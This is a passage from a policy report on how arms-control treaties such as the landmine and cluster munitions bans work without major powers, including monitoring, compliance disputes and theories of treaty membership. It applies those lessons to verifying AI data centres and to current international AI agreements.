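Missed stockpile deadlines are much easier to expose, because the government has already declared what it holds. Greece, Türkiye and Belarus all missed a deadline of 1 March 2008. The Monitor listed them as violators year after year, and other members raised the missed deadlines at their meetings. Türkiye finished destroying its stockpile in 2011. Belarus finished in 2017, with European Union money to help destroy a type of mine that is dangerous to dismantle.

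Greece sent its mines to a Bulgarian factory, where an explosion in 2014 killed 15 people and halted their destruction. At the December 2025 meeting, Greece gave the treaty's members a timetable for destroying the rest. The members urged Greece and Ukraine, which is also late in destroying its stockpile, to work faster. Public criticism kept these failures on the agenda, but Belarus also needed money and technical help to destroy its stockpile.

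Campaigners had less success with Ukraine's use of mines. They took their evidence to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's Committee on Cooperative Compliance, a group of five member states that can informally consider whether a concern is credible. The committee met Ukrainian diplomats three times in the first half of 2025 about alleged mine use and transfers from abroad, according to its *Activities and Priorities for Implementation 2025-2026* (2025). It also met Human Rights Watch and the ICBL on 18 June, the day of the third meeting. A month later Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty.

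Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) added a new allegation the following June, that people in Ukraine were now making antipersonnel mines for the armed forces. It cited public sources, including Ukrainian military units' social media accounts, but described the allegation as unconfirmed and asked members to seek an explanation from Ukraine. Outsiders could gather evidence during a war, but the treaty's members could not get Ukraine to change its conduct.

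The Monitor's 2026 editions left some allegations unresolved, including reported Israeli or American use of cluster munitions in Iran. The Monitor found evidence of new mine use on the Thai-Cambodian border but attributed it only to "unconfirmed actors", ABC News reported.

### The clarification procedure

Under Article 8 of the landmine ban, a member that suspects another of a violation can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the accused government does not give a satisfactory answer within 28 days, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the members. It can also propose a special meeting, which takes place if a third of the members agree within 14 days. Meanwhile, either side can ask the Secretary-General to mediate.

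The members' meeting first decides whether to take the matter further. If it needs more facts, it can decide by majority vote to send up to nine experts, without the accused state's consent. The state must admit them if given at least 72 hours' notice, and they can stay for up to 14 days. The state may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment and information, but must then try to show its compliance by other means. After the experts report, the meeting can ask the state to correct a violation by a set date.

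These are real inspection powers, but they can be used only if one government is willing to accuse another, and most governments prefer not to. Members handled Yemen's violation without them. The cluster munitions ban also lets members request clarification. It does not provide for a fact-finding mission, though its members could agree to create one.

### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

The Delegation of Thailand (2025) told the December 2025 meeting that Thailand was the first to use the formal procedure. Mines had injured Thai soldiers on the disputed border that July, and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them. Thailand sent the Secretary-General a request for clarification on 24 July, as fighting broke out, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It attached evidence about four incidents between 16 July and 12 August to a second letter on 22 August (Thailand's Ministry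 of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

Cambodia replied through the Secretary-General that it had laid no new mines and that the soldiers had stepped on old ones. This is plausible in general, because decades of war left that border among the most heavily mined in the world. Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, complained that Cambodia had not addressed the specific incidents, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. On 1 December Thailand formally told the UN that it was dissatisfied and asked about two more incidents.

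Thailand's best evidence comes from observers from Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei who visited the sites. The Delegation of Thailand's *Right of Reply 2* quotes the team as finding that, in every incident involving a PMN-2, a Soviet-designed mine, the mine was "freshly planted". This counts strongly against the claim that the mines were left over from earlier wars. But the team worked on the Thai side of the border and relied partly on briefings, and its finding does not show who laid the mines.

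Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to use his good offices to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. Its Public Relations Department said in *Evidence Confirms Landmines along Thai-Cambodian Border Were Newly Planted by Cambodia* that the aim was to "depoliticize" the dispute. Both governments and a UN official spoke at the December 2025 meeting. The meeting's final report "took note" of their views and condemned mine use by anyone, but did not authorise a mission or decide who was right.

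Cambodia repeated its denial in February 2026, according to AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026). The two governments argued again when the members met in Geneva that December. The Cambodian news outlet CEN (2026) reported Cambodia's complaint that Thailand had acted as accuser, investigator and judge while controlling the sites and the evidence. Cambodia also said it was ready to cooperate with any mission under Article 8. No mission seems to have gone by then, more than 16 months after Thailand's first request.

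One difficulty is that the drafters designed the missions to visit territory that the accused state controls, whereas the explosions happened on land that Thailand holds. Thailand's delegation acknowledged that the drafters had not had such a case in mind. The compliance committee was also an awkward place to settle the matter, because Cambodia was one of its five members.

Still, both governments now say they would accept an investigation, and a majority of the members could have authorised one in 2025. The others probably did not want to take sides between two members that had just been fighting. Because of the delay, Thailand has held the mines and soil for more than a year, so fewer people will find them convincing as evidence.

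### The Monitor's weaknesses and its defenders

The Monitor has the least information about secret stockpiles. For years its figure for Russia, 26.5 million antipersonnel mines, came from a 2004 statement by a Russian defence minister. It also undercounts casualties in war zones. If several of its government donors cut their aid budgets at the same time, it would have to cover fewer countries. The treaty's official support office would be a poor substitute, since it also depends on voluntary contributions and was short of money in 2025.

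The groups that write the Monitor also campaign for the bans they monitor. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) says the organization co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and contributes to the Monitor. The letterhead of the ICBL's *Statement on Compliance* (2025) lists a Cambodian campaign group as a member of the ICBL's governing board, though there is no sign that this affected the Monitor's findings on the border. Advocacy is more likely to influence how the Monitor classifies facts than whether it reports them. For example, its list of mine producers includes some countries only because they have not renounced production.

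Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Monitor in its early years and still helps lead its policy work, defends the combination as evidence-based advocacy. On this view, campaigners have a strong reason to be accurate, because one serious error would give governments an excuse to ignore them. Defenders add that the Monitor can report on any country, including those outside the treaty, which official inspectors would have no right to enter.

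The Monitor's recent conduct suggests that it is impartial. It reported that Ukraine had used mines, even though many of its donors were helping Ukraine fight Russia. It also declined to blame Cambodia for laying mines, although the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had visited the sites at Thailand's invitation. Neither government dismissed the Monitor as propaganda when they argued in Geneva. Thailand cited it in support of its accusation, and Cambodia replied that the Monitor had not identified who laid the mines.

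### What outsiders can see of AI

If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members could not send inspectors there and would depend heavily on what people can observe from a distance. The largest data centres are quite visible. Satellite images show their buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and planning documents often give their power supply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

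Campaigners have already monitored a data centre much as others monitor mines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published thermal photographs of the first Colossus site, in Memphis. The photographs showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were running.

A site's power use also roughly limits how much computing it can do. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts could run roughly 70,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, because each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the site could complete 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Some American rules have used that total as a threshold for the most powerful models.

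But a developer could use the same chips to answer customers' questions during those six weeks. Satellite images cannot show the difference, just as they could not show which Chinese silos would hold missiles. An electricity company might notice a pattern in the demand, though a developer could smooth it out. A developer could also divide the training between several sites or rent computers from another company. A better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so even a correct estimate of computing power would not show what the model can do.

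Outside researchers can test a model once its developer releases it. Before then, they depend on leaks and what the company discloses. An injury may reveal a buried mine, but a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without outsiders noticing. Campaign groups could help to monitor a limit on the size of data centres, even in countries that rejected the limit. But they could not check a rule about which models developers train or how they test them unless the companies or their governments gave outsiders access.

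## The argument that such treaties bind only states with little to give up

Most members of the landmine and cluster munitions bans have kept their main promises, although the treaties have no standing inspectors or fixed penalties. Supporters count this as a success, but sceptics suspect that governments mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. If the sceptics are right, a treaty that the major powers refuse to join mainly binds states with little to give up, and its members' compliance is no evidence that it could restrain other states.

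### Easy promises and good compliance

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states comply with most of their treaties and that fear of punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration, or economic and social changes beyond a government's control. They recommended technical and financial help, more openness, and better ways to settle disputes.

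Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but thought this showed much less about cooperation than others supposed. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

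Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Members of a shallow treaty gain little by cheating, so they need little policing. Downs and colleagues concede that any estimate of depth is crude, because it depends on guessing what states would have done without the treaty.

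They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Each would gain if both cut their tariffs, but would gain more if only the other did. A threat to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even a threat to end the deal permanently would support a cut of only about 37%.

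World trade rules show what stronger enforcement can do, even against a major power. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The EU then prepared its own tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties needed in the next presidential election. George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

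*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) contrasts this episode with Kyoto's penalty of extra cuts for countries that missed their targets. A country had to impose the penalty on itself, and could cancel it by demanding a looser limit for the next period. The landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear bans have nothing like the European threat either, so on this theory they could require only what their members were comfortable giving up.

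### Whether treaties change their members or select them

If states join a treaty because they already behave as it requires, crediting the treaty with their behaviour is an error known as the selection effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) compares this to a badly designed drug trial. If people choose whether to take a drug, the sick will tend to take it and the healthy will not, so comparing the two groups afterwards would reveal very little about the drug. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign countries to treaties.

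Political scientists have debated this argument most thoroughly in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The rule suits research because acceptance is voluntary, the Fund does not directly reward or punish countries for accepting or declining it, and yearly records show which countries restrict payments. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), found that countries that had accepted the rule were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than countries that had not.

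Von Stein used the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to examine what happened before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share of these countries with restrictions began to drop sharply, from 70% to 31%. The Fund usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Countries that eventually signed had also been less restrictive than the others long before signing.

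Von Stein then built a statistical model to allow for unmeasured influences, such as how firmly a government believed in open markets. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect of signing. The rest was a reduction of 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that the rule, which was hard to qualify for, worked mainly by screening out governments that were unlikely to comply.

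Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government that plans to join may change its conduct early to make sure it can comply. If so, the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before signing. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that compliance slipped again after the year of signing, which would be surprising if governments were trying to protect a reputation.

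Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in the new model, and showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from choices unrelated to selection, such as how each study handled time. They then matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not, using past restrictions, trade, democracy and other measures. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signings they examined. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured motives.

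A later reanalysis, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), found that both sides were partly right. It allowed for unmeasured influences with fewer rigid assumptions than von Stein had made. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points among the countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points among those that stayed out. The effect on the countries that signed lasted about a decade.

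These figures support a milder version of the sceptics' claim. The monetary rule changed its members' behaviour, but it would have changed the outsiders' behaviour more, which is probably one reason they stayed out. The effect can't be assumed to be the same size for weapons treaties, because a government that gives up currency restrictions does not risk invasion.

### Why the most valuable treaties attract the fewest members

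*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model to show that even if all states were identical, most would stay outside a treaty that would benefit all of them.

Suppose each of 100 identical states can pay 10 to act, for example by cutting its pollution. Each state that acts gives a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. A state that acts alone loses 7, so none does. If all 100 act, each receives 300 and pays 10, for a net gain of 290.

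If *k* of them form a treaty and act, each member gains 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gains 3*k*. The members decide together and act only if that leaves them better off than doing nothing, so *k* must be greater than 10/3. The smallest treaty that works therefore has four members, who gain 2 each, while outsiders gain 12 each.

In a treaty of four, no member gains by leaving. If one left, the other three would each lose 1 by acting, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. In a treaty of five, a member does gain by leaving. The other four would still find it worthwhile to act, and the state that left would get 12 without acting, instead of 5. Four is therefore the only stable number of members. Together the 100 states gain 1,160 out of a possible 29,000.

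Every member keeps its promises in this version of the model, so better compliance would not help. Barrett argues that the difficulty is getting states to join, which neither the Chayeses nor their critics had treated as a separate problem.

The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by the benefit, so a treaty attracts many members only when the cost is high compared with the benefit. In one of Barrett's examples there are 150 states, and acting costs a state 149 and gives every state a benefit of 1. All 150 join, because the treaty would fail if one left, but each gains only 1. A treaty can therefore have nearly universal membership and be nearly worthless. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying compliance.

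A trade penalty lowers the payoff from staying out. Suppose each member's trade restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 0.5, so that an outsider facing 20 members loses 10. The table compares joining with staying out for a single state.

| Other states already in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no penalty | Gain from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
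| 14 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| 15 | 38 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 99 | 290 | 297 | 247.5 |

Without the penalty, a state gets 7 more from staying out than from joining once the treaty has four members. With the penalty, a state does equally well either way when the treaty has 14 members, and does better to join when it has 15. Each new member makes staying out worse for the rest, so membership then tends to grow until every state has joined. Once all 100 states are members, a state that left would lose 42.5.

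The penalty does not get a small treaty past the tipping point. When a treaty has four members, an outsider still gains 10 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so no fifth state joins. Enough states have to join at the same time. One way to arrange this is for the treaty to take effect only after, say, 16 ratifications, so that no government is bound until the group is large enough to attract more members.

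The example also assumes that the penalty costs the members nothing and that they always impose it. In practice, trade restrictions hurt both sides, and Barrett warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, found that if countries decide separately whether to make trade conditional on cooperation, at best they face a coordination problem in which they might all cooperate, or might all hold back because each expects the others to.

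Real states also differ widely. If two of the 100 caused most of the harm, as with nuclear weapons or frontier AI, action by the other 98 would benefit everyone much less. Those two would probably also have large economies that could withstand a penalty better than most.

The Montreal Protocol passed its tipping point partly because it was easy to start. Barrett argues in a 1998 paper that the benefits of banning CFCs were so large compared with the costs that every industrialised country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. On that view, the treaty required little of its founding members that they would not have done anyway. It required more of China and India, which joined only after the members offered money as well as threatening to restrict trade.

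### What the members gave up

Sceptics would expect a treaty's members to be mainly states that gave up little by joining. How true this is varies widely among the treaties made without major powers.

The argument fits the nuclear weapons ban best. Nearly all of the ban's members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. The ban also stops them from relying on an ally's nuclear weapons, but hardly any of them wanted to, and the American allies that wanted that protection did not join.

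Kyoto's members gave up more than that, but very unevenly. In his 2008 article, Barrett compared each country's emissions in 2005 with its limit for 2008–2012, measuring the gap as a percentage of emissions in the base year, usually 1990. Eleven former communist countries were at least 17 points below their limits. Russia was about 29 points below and Ukraine about 55. He argues that Russia and its neighbours joined because their surplus allowances made membership attractive, and that China and India joined because they had no limits at all.

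Other countries faced substantial costs to comply, according to the same figures, which leave out forests and land use. Spain was 38 points above its limit, Canada 31, New Zealand 25 and Japan 13. Of these four, only Spain stayed and took on a target for the next period, though Japan also paid to cover its excess in the first. Kyoto therefore lasted best among countries that could comply at little cost, although a few governments spent substantial sums to do so.

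The landmine ban is harder for the sceptics to explain. Around four in ten of its members had no mines to destroy, and for many of them joining was little more than a declaration. But the others destroyed tens of millions of mines, and some had borders they worried about. Finland and Poland each gave up about a million mines.

Countries with minefields gave up the option of laying more, but the clearance they must do mostly benefits their own citizens, and membership helps them get foreign money for it, so not all of that work counts as a sacrifice. The slow pace of clearance and Belarus's delay in destroying its stocks look more like the administrative weakness that the Chayeses described than like cheating.

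The members of the cluster munitions ban with something to lose were mostly European, and fewer than half of all its parties had any stocks to destroy. Britain had made cluster munitions, used them in war and hoped to keep some of its newer models. It gave them all up under pressure during the final negotiations in Dublin, so it promised more than it had already planned to do.

Britain gave up less than it seems when it joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where cluster munitions were of little use, and the treaty lets British troops operate alongside American troops who still have the weapons. European members of NATO could give up cluster munitions in 2008 and still expect the alliance to have them in a war. South Korea, which had a large hostile army across its border, did not join.

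Most members of each treaty therefore gave up little, but the sceptics' claim is too strong for the landmine and cluster munitions bans, under which a sizeable minority of members destroyed weapons that their armies had bought, stored and in some cases used.

### Restraint that outlasts the government that promised it

Supporters of these treaties also argue that a treaty can matter even if its members give up little when they join. A government that has no use for a weapon can bind later governments that might want it. If a later government does want the weapon and the treaty holds, the treaty has constrained that state, not just selected states that would have complied anyway.

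The monetary rule again provides the clearest test. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that when countries that had accepted the rule changed governments, a shift from right to left weakened its effect but did not remove it. This is better evidence that the rule constrains states than a long record of compliance, because the new governments were less likely to share the preferences that had led their countries to accept it.

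Leaving a treaty can also hurt a country even if the treaty contains no penalty. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms a country's relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. A later government that considers leaving has to weigh that loss.

American landmine policy shows how easily a government can reverse a promise made outside a treaty. Donald Trump's administrations cancelled limits set by Barack Obama and Joe Biden simply by issuing new policies. Members of the landmine ban treaty also changed governments many times, but none left for 26 years after it took effect. Some of this difference comes from which states joined, since most of their governments had no pressing reason to want mines.

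When states had pressing reasons to leave, the treaties did little to stop them. Canada left Kyoto under a government that had never intended to carry it out, and five states left the landmine ban when they came to fear a Russian attack. These departures fit von Stein's suggestion that a commitment loses most of its force when the conditions behind it change. But the five withdrawals also count against the idea that the landmine ban had never bound anyone, because governments do not usually ask their parliaments to repeal a promise that does not constrain them.

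Supporters of the nuclear ban also reply that its main purpose is to influence states outside it. Downs and colleagues measure depth only by what members do differently. If a treaty signed entirely by non-nuclear states made Britain hesitate to enlarge its arsenal, it would be useful despite having no depth by this measure. The objection to the measure is fair, but it supports the treaty only if there is evidence that an outside state has changed its behaviour, and Britain raised the limit on its warheads within two months of the ban taking effect.

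### Evidence that could settle the question

The timing of disarmament can help show whether a treaty changed what its members did or mainly attracted states that would have disarmed anyway. A state that scraps its weapons before joining had probably already decided to give them up. If it scraps them after joining and finishes close to the deadline, the treaty probably determined at least the date. Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 and finished destroying its mines in 2015, which suggests that it destroyed them because of the treaty. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in December 2012, after it had destroyed nearly all of its mines. Ratification mostly confirmed a decision Poland had already carried out, though signing may have influenced that decision.

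Comparing similar armies inside and outside a treaty also helps test the argument. Britain and the United States fought the same wars in the years before 2008 and knew the same things about duds. In 2008 Britain promised to destroy all its cluster munitions, and the United States set itself a deadline to stop using the unreliable ones. Britain kept its promise, but the United States dropped its deadline and is now buying new cluster munitions. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has more to gain from American weapons than the United States has from British ones. Still, the two policies moved further apart after 2008, and Britain's legal duty to the other treaty members is plausibly part of the reason.

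The most informative cases are members that keep to a treaty after it starts to put them at a disadvantage. These cases are rare because few members have fought a major war while bound by these treaties. Ukraine is the main example of one that has, and it used mines. Lebanon has now joined the landmine ban, although its neighbours have not. If its army fought another war and laid no mines, that would be better evidence that the treaty constrains its members than decades of compliance by countries at peace.

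## AI agreements tried so far with a major power absent or opposed

Governments have tried at least three times to agree on rules for AI while the United States, Russia or China was absent or resisting. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, the Council of Europe opened a human rights convention on AI for signature in 2024, and Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" in November 2026. None of the three limits how capable new models can be, and neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding rule under any of them.

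### Autonomous weapons and the landmine model

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London in April 2013, was modelled closely on the landmine campaign. Jody Williams helped to found it, and Mary Wareham, who had run Landmine Monitor, was its first coordinator. The campaigners wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. Acting that early put them at a disadvantage, because they could show governments almost no injured people, while the landmine campaign could show thousands.

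The members of the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in May 2014, and a formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons favour banning those that people cannot adequately control and limiting the rest, for example in where they may operate and for how long. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept such a ban and give up very little.

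In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The resolution only asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to every country. Russia again voted against and the United States in favour, while India no longer voted against.

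The American position changed in December 2025, when the United States joined Russia in voting against the third resolution and China abstained. The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and urged the CCW's members to finish their text with a view to negotiations. The change of president probably explains most of the American shift, but the first two resolutions were also easier to support, since they asked for a report and some meetings.

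With majorities this large, Austria and the other sponsors could have tried to start treaty negotiations in the Assembly. Instead, they presented the New York meetings as a complement to the Geneva talks. India had objected in 2023 that a second forum would duplicate the first, and many governments still hoped that the countries that make the weapons would join an agreement reached in Geneva.

### What the majority gave away in November 2026

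The expert group finished its work in September 2026 with a report that, according to Løvold, the United States and Russia had heavily watered down. In November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day.

Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 countries in favor of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about 77% of its 128 members, more than the two-thirds majority that could have adopted the landmine ban in Oslo.

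Those governments still had to bargain with the few that objected. To bring in Russia and the United States, they gave up the binding protocol and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol. Then they dropped that presumption. The proposed content also shrank. Under one draft, the agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

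The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty.

The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation.

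The majority's concessions kept the main military powers in the talks for two more years. That has some value, because a treaty without them would leave out many of the armies most likely to field the weapons. But the two governments promised nothing about their own weapons, whereas Russia and Japan at least ratified Kyoto after its supporters weakened it for them.

No government appears to have proposed leaving the CCW since the conference, though Løvold argues that states serious about the problem will have to pursue rules outside it. Some of the groundwork for a separate treaty exists. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in 2023, and Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that more than 140 countries attended. But nobody has yet set a date for signing a treaty, the way Canada did for the landmine ban.

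If they did get a treaty, it would restrict how armies use AI to choose and attack targets. A company could still train any model, and an army outside the treaty could buy it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

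The text, printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), is mostly about how AI systems affect people's rights. Governments must take measures to protect privacy, equality, elections and the independence of courts. If a system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to complain and get enough information to contest the decision. Governments must also have a process for assessing and reducing risks, which should include testing systems before their first use "where appropriate".

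The convention leaves much of the detail to each government. It bans no use of AI, and requires each member only to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses that the member considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention exempts most of what a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover. It does not apply to national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a much more capable model, the convention would therefore normally not apply until someone made the model available.

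The main dispute with the United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, was over whether the convention should cover private companies. Press reports at the time said that American officials wanted it to cover only public authorities, with coverage of companies optional. Under the compromise the negotiators reached, members must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures".

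Countries already have different obligations because of this choice. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's rules to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Most signatories have not yet declared which they will do, and can wait until they ratify.

The United States signed the convention on the first day, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. Donald Trump's government has shown little interest in new international rules on AI. The compromise on companies therefore got the Europeans an American signature but did not bind the United States to the rules, and it weakened the convention for everyone else.

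China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for "repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship, and refer to cooperation with states that "share the same values". These passages would make it awkward for China to join, although the Council of Europe wants countries from all over the world to do so.

### One ratification out of five

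The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By September 2026 it had 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026).

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, but this does not count towards the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. EU governments also decided that only the EU should join, because the convention overlaps with EU law. At least for now, this rules out separate ratifications by the 27 EU countries, so the three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members.

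Fifteen of those 19 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Besides the EU, the other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Three ratifications from the 15 and one more from any signatory would be enough to bring the convention into force, so it does not depend on the United States. Switzerland discussed ratification at a conference in Zurich in September 2026.

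The convention adds very little for the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the convention's rules largely coincide with the EU's 2024 AI Act, and that the EU will carry it out only through that act and other existing EU laws. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the convention is shallow, because its only party was already doing what it requires.

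The convention could matter more later if a future majority in Brussels wanted to repeal parts of the AI Act. Once in force, it would oblige the EU to keep some equivalent protection or withdraw from the convention. Opponents were well short of a majority when the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

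### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an agreement that includes the largest powers. He first said in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to arrange a global AI deal, presenting the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the deal would be called the Manchester Compact.

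The day before, the directors of the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. AI companies were already using AI to develop new models. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

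Burnham's office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. People should be able to intervene in what an advanced system does, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing a Politico analysis, reports that Britain's first task would be to get the G20 to agree on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

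These are principles, and Britain has not published a treaty text. Nothing announced would cap the size of a training run or stop a company from building a more capable system. Independent checks could delay a dangerous model if the checkers had the power to refuse approval, but the government has not said they would have that power. The institute's letter also raises a difficulty for the compact, because governments could promise human control of AI without anyone knowing how to provide it for the most capable models.

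### The American position and the G20

In September, before Burnham announced the compact, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy, although its officials were divided.

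Enikos reports American reservations about the British plan, China's own ambitions, and warnings from technology companies. No government seems to have formally accepted or rejected the compact in its first week. Burnham has started with principles and technical standards, which at least avoids asking for the kind of body that the United States said it would oppose.

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration contained no obligations. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 others endorsed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

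The G20 normally works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so American opposition could weaken the compact or stop the group from adopting it. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration over its objections. Britain could try the same in 2027, but the United States would be harder to ignore on AI than on most of what the leaders discussed in Johannesburg, because its companies build so many of the models the compact is about.

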